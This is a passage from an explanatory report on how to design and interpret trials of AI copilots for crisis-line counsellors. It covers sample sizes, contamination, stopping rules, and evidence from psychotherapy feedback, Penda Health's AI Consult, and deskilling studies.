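This null result makes a large boost to confidence unlikely, but it is compatible with a small gain or a noticeable loss. The 95% interval runs from about 1.1 points lower with the tool to 0.4 points higher, assuming the statistical model's estimate was close to the raw difference. Counsellors with the tool also returned fewer questionnaires each, and the shifts they didn't rate may have gone differently from the ones they did.

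The analysis adjusted for how much help counsellors requested from the floor manager, and this could have hidden a real benefit of the tool. If the tool raised counsellors' confidence partly by answering questions they would otherwise have taken to the manager, the adjustment removed that part of its effect. Researchers should adjust only for things that random assignment cannot have changed, such as the counsellor's experience or the type of shift.

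Counsellors also rarely used the tool as the researchers intended. Of the 188 uses, eight had corrupted data and 28 came at the very beginning or end of a chat, when the counsellor was probably trying it out. In 88 of the other 152, the timing was wrong, for example because the counsellor had already replied or the help-seeker was still typing. Salmi and colleagues suggest that counsellors may not have trusted the tool at first. Some may have been checking a reply they had just sent, a sensible use that the researchers counted as an error.

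Of the 64 well-timed requests, 53 (83%) produced at least one usable suggestion. Counsellors adopted a suggestion in 15 of those cases, used parts of a suggestion in 21, and wrote something else in 17. Two of the researchers decided what counted as usable, and one of them had built the software, so independent judges might have been stricter. Even by the researchers' count, counsellors drew on a usable, well-timed suggestion in only 36 of the 180 uses with intact data, which could hardly have changed how they rated a whole shift.

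The trial measured no outcomes for help-seekers, and ten shifts would have been too few to show slow changes in skill. It also lost 25 of its first 40 counsellors because they did not return questionnaires. Counsellors had to enter a personal code to open the tool and again to fill in the questionnaire, and the researchers recommend removing such hurdles. A trial would avoid losing counsellors this way if the chat software assigned the groups and recorded the main outcome automatically.

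### How many conversations and counsellors

A trial of a serious outcome needs far more data. Take an outcome that affects 1% of help-seekers, such as a suicide attempt within a month, and a copilot that halves it to 0.5%. The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 0.01 and 0.005, n is 4,665. The trial would then expect about 47 attempts in one group and 23 in the other, so its conclusion would rest on roughly 70 events.

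This calculation treats every conversation as independent. If chance assigns counsellors, it is too optimistic, because conversations with the same counsellor tend to turn out alike. The number of conversations has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations per counsellor and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same counsellor. With 50 conversations each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. Each group then needs about 16,100 conversations from 322 counsellors.

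Collecting more chats from each counsellor helps only a little. With 200 chats each, a group still needs 255 counsellors, and it needs at least 233 however many chats each counsellor contributes. The Indian line had given its copilot to a little over 200 counsellors in total, so it could not run this trial alone by randomising counsellors. However, the number needed depends heavily on the correlation. If the correlation were 0.01, about 140 counsellors per group with 50 chats each would be enough. A service should estimate the correlation from its own records before choosing a design.

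Missing answers increase the required sample size further. In the interviews with US Lifeline callers, about 54% of the people asked took part, and the rest refused or could not be reached. At that rate, each group would need nearly 30,000 conversations to get 16,100 completed follow-ups.

Randomising conversations avoids the multiplier if each counsellor has similar numbers of chats with and without the tool. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends randomising individuals wherever possible, partly because exposing more people to research than necessary is unethical. The drawback is contamination, which means the comparison group gets some of the treatment. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on mental health trials, reports that typically about one in eight people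 in the comparison group received the treatment under test. The main causes were clinicians treating both groups, and colleagues or participants talking to each other.

Tolerating contamination often requires fewer conversations than preventing it. If the comparison group gets an eighth of the copilot's effect, the measured difference shrinks to seven-eighths of its true size and the trial needs 1 ÷ 0.875² = 1.31 times as many conversations, or about 6,100 per group. Even if randomising counsellors prevented all contamination, it would save conversations only if contamination would otherwise exceed 46%. Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, similarly predicted that randomising clusters such as therapists is worthwhile only when contamination is high, the correlation within clusters is modest and each cluster is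 small.

A larger sample makes a diluted effect easier to detect but does not correct its size. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* notes that contamination usually affects one group more than the other and can then shrink or exaggerate the result. If counsellors lose unaided skill, randomising more conversations makes the estimate more precise but still wrong. Randomising conversations is therefore reasonable for a trial of a few weeks, but a trial of several months needs some counsellors who never have the copilot.

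### The effect of having the tool and the effect of using it

The intention-to-treat effect shows what having the tool achieves. Managers also want to know how much it helps when counsellors open it. Comparing chats by actual use would bring back confounding, but researchers can estimate this effect from the randomised groups:

effect among users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use between the groups

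In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 conversations in each group, 620 people felt better with the copilot available and 600 without it, a gain of two percentage points. Counsellors opened the copilot in 400 of the 1,000 conversations where it was available. If all 20 additional good outcomes came from those 400 conversations, the gain in them was 20 ÷ 400, or five percentage points.

That holds only if having the copilot available changes nothing in the other 600 chats. But a counsellor may concentrate less because a draft is one click away, or may reuse a phrase from an earlier chat. If availability alone lowered the rate of good outcomes in the 600 chats by one percentage point, there would be six fewer good outcomes there, and the 400 chats must have gained 26, or 6.5 points. If it raised the rate by one point, the gain in the 400 chats was only 3.5 points.

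ChatGPT use in the comparison group also changes the calculation. If those counsellors consulted it in 10% of their chats and it helped equally, the difference in use would be 30 percentage points instead of 40, and the estimated gain would be 6.7 points.

Even if the five-point estimate is correct, it applies only to the kinds of chat in which counsellors chose to open the copilot. A manager who made the copilot compulsory could not expect the same effect in every chat, because counsellors presumably skipped it where they had less use for it.

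Low use also increases the number of conversations a trial needs. Before any allowance for clustering, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 conversations per group, and detecting a rise from 60% to 62% takes about 9,320. A service whose counsellors open the copilot in only 40% of chats should plan for the larger number, or first find out why they don't use it more often.

### When to stop a trial

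A trial with thousands of conversations lasts for months, and someone has to check while it runs whether the copilot is doing harm. But each check is another opportunity to mistake random variation for an effect. If researchers test a copilot that has no effect at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, they have about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that it has one.

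A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at early checks, such as p below 0.001, and keep the usual threshold for the end. This makes sense when the copilot appears to help, since stopping too soon can exaggerate the benefit. When it appears to cause harm, a service should act on weaker evidence, because continuing could lead to deaths, while pausing the copilot returns counsellors to working as they did before.

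Statistical rules alone are too slow for rare events. Suppose that after 2,000 conversations per group there have been 20 suicide attempts without the copilot and 40 with it. If the conversations were independent, p would be about 0.009. With the multiplier of 3.45 for clustering, p is 0.16, so a conventional test would not find a statistically significant difference even though the number of attempts has doubled.

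The stopping rules therefore also need triggers that do not depend on a comparison. One might be a help-seeker receiving a draft that describes a suicide method or gives a false emergency number. The service would then switch the copilot off for everyone the same day, even if the copilot group was doing better on average, and resume only after finding and fixing the cause.

An independent safety board should make the larger decisions. It needs a statistician and a clinician who knows suicide prevention, and ideally someone who has used a crisis line. None of them should work for the service, the developer or the research team. The board should see the results by group, while managers and researchers should not. Otherwise, a manager who learned that the copilot group was doing worse might start coaching its counsellors, and a developer might press to end the trial early while the results looked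 good. The board should agree the rules with the researchers before the first counselling conversation and have the authority to stop the trial.

### Danger in the comparison group

*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* notes that ethical considerations limit the use of adequate control groups in helpline research. This is less of a problem in a copilot trial, because everyone in the comparison group still reaches a counsellor. It becomes difficult when software also reads the comparison group's chats.

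Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access, recording the warnings they would have received. This let the researchers compare the same measure in both groups, but it also meant that the software sometimes detected a danger without warning the clinician. Staff filed five patient safety reports about the comparison group. In three of them, the hidden red alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died.

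These cases do not prove that showing the alerts would have saved anyone. About 40% of visits in the comparison group ended with an unresolved red alert, so some bad outcomes would follow a hidden alert by chance. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

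Even so, a crisis line would find it hard to justify storing a warning of immediate danger that no one reads. It could show such warnings to counsellors in both groups and randomise only the drafts. The trial could then measure the effect of the drafts but not of the warnings. Alternatively, the software could analyse the comparison chats only after they end, with a supervisor reading any alarming ones straight away, but by then the person may be impossible to reach.

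Counsellors' existing duties also apply in both groups. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) requires Lifeline centres to act when a caller is attempting suicide or at imminent risk, if necessary by sending emergency services without the caller's consent. Supervisors must be available at all hours. Centres must also try to confirm that help arrived, because in sample data from a New York centre, emergency services did not see or transport nearly a third of the callers for whom the centre had requested a rescue. A trial protocol should not delay any of these steps, even to keep the groups comparable.

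Researchers take on a similar duty when they contact people afterwards. Crisis Now reports that Gould hires only people with crisis-line or equivalent experience to interview former callers, and that these interviewers connect anyone in distress back to the crisis centre. Such calls may help people in both groups and so reduce the difference the trial is trying to detect. The service should still make the calls and plan for a larger sample to allow for this.

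## What trials found when decision support was followed through to patients

The trials that come closest to linking advice given to practitioners with patient outcomes are in psychotherapy and general medicine, where patients return for several sessions or agree to a phone call. Practitioners in these trials received warnings or recommendations that they were free to ignore, as a counsellor can ignore a copilot's draft.

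### Alerts about patients who are not improving

Psychotherapists had a simple kind of decision support, called outcome feedback, before language models existed. Software compares a patient's questionnaire scores with the usual progress of similar patients and alerts the therapist if the patient is doing worse.

Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, tested such alerts with 2,233 patients at eight National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England. The trial randomly assigned 77 therapists to work with or without the alerts. All of them could see a chart of each patient's scores. The 39 in the alert group also saw the range expected for similar patients, and a red signal if the patient's symptoms were worse than that range. They were trained to discuss the signal with the patient, look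 for what was blocking progress and take the case to their supervisor.

Across all patients, the alerts made no significant difference to symptoms at the end of treatment. They did help the 58% of patients whom the software classed as "not on track". In the statistical model, these patients finished 0.84 points lower on the PHQ-9, the 27-point depression questionnaire, if their therapist had the alerts. Patients who were on track finished 0.19 points higher if their therapist had them. The paper's headline figure of 1.03 points is the difference between these two effects. The average benefit across all patients was about 0.4 points.

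The paper also reports an effect size of 0.23 standard deviations for patients not on track. This figure probably overstates the benefit because it matches the raw difference of 1.64 points between the groups' final scores, and the patients in the alert group had started about one point lower.

Symptoms became reliably worse in 4.2% of patients whose therapists had alerts, compared with 7.2% of the others. The alerts seem to have prevented some patients from getting worse, but not to have helped many more improve.

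Delgadillo and colleagues had no objective data on whether therapists discussed the signals with patients or supervisors. Therapists in the alert group had also taken a six-and-a-half-hour course that covered clinical troubleshooting, so the training may account for part of the benefit. Feedback does not help everyone, and the paper cites an earlier study in which it may have worsened outcomes for off-track patients with certain personality disorders.

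A system at the University of Trier in Germany also recommends what the therapist should do. According to *Why do patients go off track?*, the Trier Treatment Navigator first estimates the patient's risk of dropping out and predicts the best strategy for the first ten sessions. From session six to session 30, it repeatedly recalculates how much distress would mark the patient as at risk, using records of similar patients who improved, drawn from an archive of 1,234. It also offers tools for changing the strategy. Therapists can overrule the system, according to *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*. *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017) sets out a plan to test feedback to therapists with 423 patients, and to examine which patients it helps and how.

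### Feedback in a crisis team

The psychotherapy trial whose patients most resemble those of a crisis line had a less encouraging result. *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry; a randomised controlled trial* (van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) studied an Amsterdam team that treats people who need help within 24 hours, for example because of a risk of suicide. Patients in the feedback group rated their wellbeing before each session and the session at its end, and discussed both ratings with the therapist. If the first sessions brought no improvement, the therapist had to consult a colleague.

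After six weeks, patients with feedback had improved less than those with usual care. Their symptoms had fallen by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.56, and 32% had clearly improved, compared with 51%. At twelve weeks, the main endpoint chosen in advance, the groups did not differ significantly.

The six-week result comes from 188 of the study's 287 patients, so missing answers could have distorted it, although two analyses that allowed for missing data agreed with it. The same therapists treated both groups and may have applied what they learned from feedback to all their patients. That would normally make the groups more alike, so it does not easily explain why one group did worse.

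Van Oenen and colleagues suggest that people in crisis are less able to reflect on their treatment, and that repeatedly seeing their own low scores may have demoralised them. A copilot that clients did not see would not have this effect, but a tool that prompted counsellors to keep asking for distress ratings might.

Scores on the short wellbeing scale that patients discussed with their therapists did not differ significantly at six weeks. The harm appeared only on separate questionnaires that the therapists did not use. Patients may have answered more favourably when they knew their therapist would see their answers. A copilot study should therefore measure outcomes with questions that neither the counsellor nor the tool uses during the chat.

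### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health's studies of AI Consult examined whether patients do better when clinicians make fewer mistakes. The tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and responds with a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red pop-up but can leave their decision unchanged.

Korom and colleagues randomly gave half the clinicians access to AI Consult and asked 108 physicians to rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These figures imply that about 49% of visits had a treatment error with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

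Penda phoned patients eight days later, but only about 39% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

The two sets of results suggest that not every error harms a patient. More than half the visits without the tool contained what reviewers considered a meaningful treatment error, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt at least a bit better eight days later. Many of them presumably had illnesses that clear up even without the right treatment. Removing errors will hardly change how soon these patients feel better, though it may spare them an unnecessary antibiotic.

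Some of the improvement may also have come from fuller notes rather than better care. Reviewers saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote more. By the end, their median note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. A clinician who examined a child carefully but wrote little could appear to have made an error. Two physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

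When language models rated the notes instead, the measured benefit was larger, with 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had already been judging the notes during the visit. If clinicians revise their notes until one model flags no problems, another model will probably rate those notes well too. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study, employed several of its authors and took part in the analysis.

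Patients' behaviour can make worse care look better. Patients prescribed inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medicine (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. Similarly, a help-seeker might prefer a counselling chat that avoided a painful but necessary question.

### A trial with patients' recovery as its main outcome

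*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second trial at Penda, which ran from April to July 2025 and was designed around patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult in 16 clinics. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit, and tried again daily if nobody answered. They lost contact with only 90 of about 9,700 patients.

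The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or specialist care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

Adjusting for clinic and clinician reversed the direction of the result. The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The reversal probably has to do with which clinics the patients came from. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of those in the comparison group. If failures were more common there, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Michigan Public (2026) reported the adjusted figure, describing it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not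 statistically significant. A crisis line could reduce this kind of imbalance by randomising counsellors separately within each site.

The trial does not rule out that reducing errors helps patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Since only about 20 in 1,000 patients had a failure, that range includes both a very large benefit and none. The researchers had planned for a tool that would halve the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They would have needed about 32,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, using the trial's own allowance for clustering. For rarer events such as hospitalisation and death, they estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients, and Michigan Public gives a figure of about 139,000 people for a further trial.

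As in the first study, the notes improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians were partly rating text written by the AI.

The researchers found less sign of a change in what clinicians did. They saw no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the incorrect use of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the results suggest that the effect of decision support may have weakened between the written plan and the care given, before it could influence the patient's recovery. Coiera's rehabilitation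 teams had a similar problem turning decisions into action.

### Doctors with language models

Other trials of clinicians using language models mostly measure performance on written cases. *AI Consilium* describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their decisions about managing patients but slowed them down.

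*AI Consilium* also summarises two 2026 reviews that combine results from such studies. On several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone, though the size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The reviews also found substantial risks of bias, including publication bias, where studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. Even an unbiased average would show only how well clinicians performed, not what happened to patients.

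### An AI tool for patients in NHS group therapy

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger improvements in patient outcomes. Therapists at five NHS services offered all 244 group therapy patients in the study Limbic Care, a chatbot app that guides patients through exercises between sessions. The 150 who used it had a recovery rate 25 percentage points higher than the 94 who used ordinary worksheets, and a dropout rate 23 points lower.

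The app served patients and gave therapists no advice, so the study provides no direct evidence on decision support for practitioners. The study was also not randomised. Patients chose whether to use the app, and those who did may have been more motivated or better organised. The analysis adjusted for initial symptoms, sex and sexual orientation, but the study did not measure motivation.

Motivation alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 200 patients are offered an app that has no effect. Of the 100 who are highly motivated, 90 use it, compared with 30 of the other 100. If 60% of the motivated patients and 20% of the others recover, then 60 of the 120 users recover (50%), compared with 20 of the 80 non-users (25%).

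Patients who completed more exercises in the app also had better outcomes, which Habicht and colleagues take as further evidence that the app works. But staying in therapy longer could explain both the heavier use and the better outcomes, since it gives patients more time to complete exercises. Long chats similarly give counsellors more chances to open a copilot. Only 19% of users were still working through the app's materials in week six.

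Limbic, which makes the app, funded the study, employed four of its authors and paid two others as consultants. The paper calls for a randomised trial. Until there is one, the 25-point gap is weak evidence even for this app.

### Whether benefit depends on following the advice

The randomised studies recorded very different things about how practitioners used what they were shown:

| Study | What practitioners saw | How far they followed it | Result for patients |
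|---|---|---|---|
| Delgadillo and colleagues | Red signal if symptoms were worse than expected | No objective data | No overall difference in symptoms; small benefit for patients not on track |
| van Oenen and colleagues | Patients' ratings of their wellbeing and of the session | 67% of staff therapists reported using it properly in over 70% of sessions | Less improvement at six weeks, no difference at twelve |
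| Korom and colleagues | Green, yellow and red warnings | Red alerts left unresolved in 20% of visits with the tool by the end, 40% without | No significant difference in feeling better after eight days |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Green, yellow and red warnings | Of 1,000 red alerts, fully followed 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not followed 23.2% | No significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days |

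In the second Penda trial, the reviewing physicians considered 92% of the 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so. They also judged that clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the other 805 they set aside all or part of it without good reason. Patients may therefore have missed some of the potential benefit because clinicians relied too little on the advice.

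Comparing patients whose practitioner followed the advice with patients whose practitioner did not is confounded even inside a randomised trial, as is comparing chats by actual use. A therapist in Trier might overrule the recommended strategy because the patient has just lost their job and their marriage has ended, information the algorithm doesn't have. If that patient does badly, ignoring the algorithm will look harmful. Conscientious practitioners may also be more likely to read alerts and to do everything else well.

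In the first Penda study, reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. This is good evidence that the alerts identify poor care. Resolving every alert would not necessarily halve the errors, though, because visits that end in red may involve harder cases or less careful clinicians.

The change in the difference between the randomised groups gives a better clue. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues without it would have, and made only 4% fewer treatment errors. Penda then arranged for respected colleagues to coach them, and showed each clinician how their record on red alerts compared with others'. Unresolved alerts fell by about half, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%. This fits the idea that the benefit depends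 on following the advice. However, Penda had also made the tool faster and improved its instructions, and the intervals around the two estimates overlap.

A service could test the idea by giving every counsellor the copilot and coaching a randomly chosen half in how to use it. If the coached counsellors acted on more of the good suggestions and their help-seekers did better, that would be evidence that use matters. Coaching could also improve counselling directly, so it should cover only the tool. A target for accepting suggestions would be a mistake, because it would encourage counsellors to accept the bad ones too. Even at Penda, the physicians judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

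### What carries over to counselling by text

In both English psychotherapy and Kenyan primary care, the benefit was larger where a warning had appeared. Among Penda visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 31.5%, twice the figure for all visits. This comparison may be biased, because clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, so their remaining alerts may have concerned different kinds of case. But the pattern is plausible, since a warning can do little for a patient who was going to be fine. A copilot trial should therefore plan in advance to analyse the chats where the tool could add something important, such as those where the help-seeker hinted at suicide. Software should identify these chats from the help-seeker's first messages, before the copilot can influence the conversation.

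Outcome feedback does not transfer to a single crisis chat because it needs scores from several sessions. It would suit email counselling, or people who contact a service repeatedly and agree to have their conversations linked. Therapists who receive outcome feedback have days to think about a signal and a supervisor to discuss it with, whereas a counsellor with a copilot has seconds to decide and often sees the draft before forming a view. AI Consult comments only after the clinician has written something, which may be why clinicians learned from it. The Penda results are therefore a better guide to tools that check a counsellor's reply than to tools that draft it.

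The consequences of any added time may also differ between settings. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. In the second, it lasted 11 minutes in both groups. A few extra minutes are tolerable in a consulting room, but on a crisis line they may keep other people waiting.

Better decisions can be expected to improve outcomes more directly in counselling, because a counsellor's words, unlike a clinician's notes, are themselves the help that the person receives. Bad outcomes are also far more common. About 41% of the suicidal callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed had thought about killing themselves again within two weeks or so, whereas 2% of Penda's patients had a treatment failure. Detecting a reduction of a quarter takes about 10,800 people per group if the starting rate is 2%, but about 350 if it is 40%, before any allowance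 for clustering or missing answers. A crisis line could therefore run an informative trial with far fewer people than Penda would need, provided it could reach them afterwards.

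## How skill, reliance and the tool change over months

A trial large enough to measure help-seekers' outcomes will run for months, and in that time both the counsellors and the copilot change. Counsellors may learn from the drafts, lose practice at working without them, trust them more or less than at first, or leave the service. The developer may also replace the model. A study of a few weeks will miss most of these changes, and a longer one can miss them too if it reports only a single average.

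Suppose a service regularly tests how often its counsellors ask about suicide when they should, with no copilot on the screen:

| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors who normally have the copilot | 64% | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| Counsellors who never have it | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Difference in points | +4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The first counsellors given the copilot learned from it but then lost practice, and by month six they were missing more than their colleagues. On average, though, the copilot seems to have no effect on skill.

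Each kind of change needs its own measure:

| Change | Measure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors learn from the tool | Quality of their live chats without it, compared with colleagues who never had it | Monthly |
| Counsellors lose practice | Performance with standard simulated clients, scored separately for each skill | Before introduction, then after 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Counsellors trust the tool more or less | Share of wrong drafts they send and of right drafts they reject | Monthly audit, with planted mistakes every three months |
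| Counsellors leave | Date of each counsellor's last chat, and the reason for leaving | Continuously |
| The developer updates the tool | Version behind each draft, and drafts for a fixed set of old messages | With every draft, and at every update |

### The first 50 conversations and the latest 50

Counsellors also change when they have no copilot, so a study needs a baseline for their ordinary development. *Adapting from Downturns*, which researchers at Cornell University and Crisis Text Line published in September 2026, is useful for this because its 1.5 million conversations date from 2015 to 2020, before ChatGPT.

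A language model scored how well each conversation ended, from 1 to 5. It gave low scores when the texter left abruptly and high scores when the texter seemed calmer and supported. Its scores had 94% agreement with human judgements.

The researchers first checked whether the score depended on the counsellor. They split each counsellor's first 50 conversations into odd- and even-numbered ones and compared the two averages. The correlation was 0.45, against 0.009 when the two averages came from different counsellors. Counsellors therefore differ consistently, although chance still has a large effect on an average of 25 conversations.

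The researchers measured improvement by subtracting each counsellor's average score over their first 50 conversations from their average over the latest 50. They included only counsellors with at least 125 conversations, who had been on the platform for an average of 20 months. Scores rose overall, but 36% of these counsellors did not improve.

Some of that 36% will be due to chance. In the conversations used for the study's prediction task, the spread of scores implies a standard deviation of about 1.25, so the difference between two averages of 50 conversations each has a standard error of about 0.25. A counsellor whose skill did not change would appear to rise or fall by more than a quarter of a point about a third of the time. This noise matters much less when comparing groups. With 200 counsellors in each of two groups, it adds a standard error of only 0.025 to the difference between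 their average changes, though real variation between people adds more.

### What counsellors do differently at difficult moments

The researchers also wanted to predict early on who would improve. They trained the same kind of forecasting model as *Hanging in the Balance* and looked for "downturns", moments when the predicted risk of disengagement rose sharply. The size of the downturn at the counsellor's message u<sub>k</sub> is

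RD<sub>k</sub> = P(disengagement | u<sub>1</sub> … u<sub>k+1</sub>) − P(disengagement | u<sub>1</sub> … u<sub>k−1</sub>)

If the forecast is 30% before the counsellor's message and 65% after the texter's answer, the downturn is 35 points. The researchers took the largest downturn in each early conversation that scored 1 or 2. They then searched the counsellor's later conversations for the moment when the texter's last two messages were most similar, and had a language model describe how the counsellor's replies had changed.

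A texter told one counsellor that they had been wanting to die for a week. The counsellor praised the texter's openness and asked for their first name. In a similar chat much later, the same counsellor asked what had happened recently. The researchers count this as progress, and it probably is. But the counsellor didn't ask about a plan or access to means in either reply, and a supervisor might consider that the more serious gap.

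To predict which counsellors would improve, the researchers trained the system on counsellors' early and late replies, then applied it to changes within the first 50 conversations. It had to distinguish the quarter of counsellors who later improved most from the quarter who improved least, with the two groups matched on early performance. It was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 57.5% for the best system that read the transcripts directly. The test covered about 300 counsellors, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 67%. The researchers say the system is not ready for decisions about training or supervision.

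For a copilot study, the scores are more useful than the predictions. A service could randomly assign counsellors to work with or without the copilot and compare how much each group's scores change. To measure skill, it would have to score chats in which the copilot was off for both groups. Otherwise the copilot group's later scores would measure the counsellor and the copilot together.

The comparison is harder for beginners who have the copilot from their first chat, because the copilot may already affect their early scores. Suppose beginners with the copilot go from 3.6 to 3.8, while those without it go from 3.3 to 3.7. The first group improves half as much but still scores higher. Researchers should therefore compare beginners' later scores, and use the change in scores only for staff they measured before the copilot arrived.

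### Counsellors who leave

Only 23% of the Crisis Text Line counsellors had more than 125 conversations. Some of the rest may have joined shortly before the data ended, but many must have left. An analysis of only those who stayed can be biased if the copilot affects who stays.

A copilot can seem to slow learning because it changes which counsellors stay. Suppose that in a group of 100 counsellors without the copilot, 20 reach 125 conversations, and their scores rise by 0.4 on average. In a group of 100 with the copilot, 20 similar counsellors also improve by 0.4, but another 20 who would otherwise have given up reach 125 conversations too, and they improve by 0.1. The average improvement with the copilot is then 0.25, although nobody learned less and the service has twice as many experienced counsellors. If struggling counsellors instead left because of the copilot, it would seem to speed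 up learning.

A study should report how many counsellors remain in each group each month, and test everyone at fixed times after they start, including leavers who agree to take part. It should also ask people why they left, because the log doesn't record whether a volunteer found a job or felt reduced to approving drafts, and only the second reason is an effect of the copilot. New recruits should be randomly assigned too, since managers might otherwise give the copilot to those who seem to need it most.

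### Learning from AI feedback

Some experimental evidence suggests that beginners can learn from AI. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested CARE, a training system with the same name as the suggestion tool for peer counsellors. They recruited 94 novices in the US and UK, most of whom had studied psychology, social work, nursing or counselling. Each talked to one simulated client for ten minutes, practised with a second for 20 minutes and talked to a third for ten. During the practice, a random half could read AI feedback on the replies they had sent, with suggested alternatives.

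Software then measured the share of each person's replies that showed strong empathy. It rose by 5.4 percentage points in the feedback group and fell by 9.6 points in the group that only practised. The 15-point gap, an effect size (d) of 0.72 standard deviations, is large for such a short exercise. But nearly two-thirds of it came from the decline in the practice-only group, and the rise in the feedback group was not statistically significant by itself.

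Empathy may have declined among novices without feedback because the simulated clients reacted the same way whether or not they received it, which gave those novices little reason to keep showing it. The clients did resist advice, which may be why novices in both groups gave bad advice less often. The third client was also less open about feelings, which may have lowered empathy scores in both groups.

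People who only practised became more confident in their listening and questioning even as their empathy fell, so their confidence was a poor guide to their skill. A copilot study that asked counsellors whether they had become more skilled could likewise get the wrong answer.

The experiment was a single 75-minute session, and the final test came minutes after the practice. Louie and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted or carried over to real help-seekers, and they had no group that trained without AI. CARE comments on replies people have already written, so the result does not show that reading a copilot's drafts teaches anything. Over months, feedback could drive people away. One participant, who received suggested improvements to six of seven replies, felt that nothing would ever be right for the AI.

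### What happened to doctors in Poland

Colonoscopy provides the best-known evidence that experienced professionals may do worse without AI after getting used to it. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

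Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done without the software (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

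In those later months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software. The software seems to add about three percentage points compared with unaided examinations from the same months, but it adds nothing compared with the doctors' earlier unaided work.

There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the fall. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could explain the result. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits.

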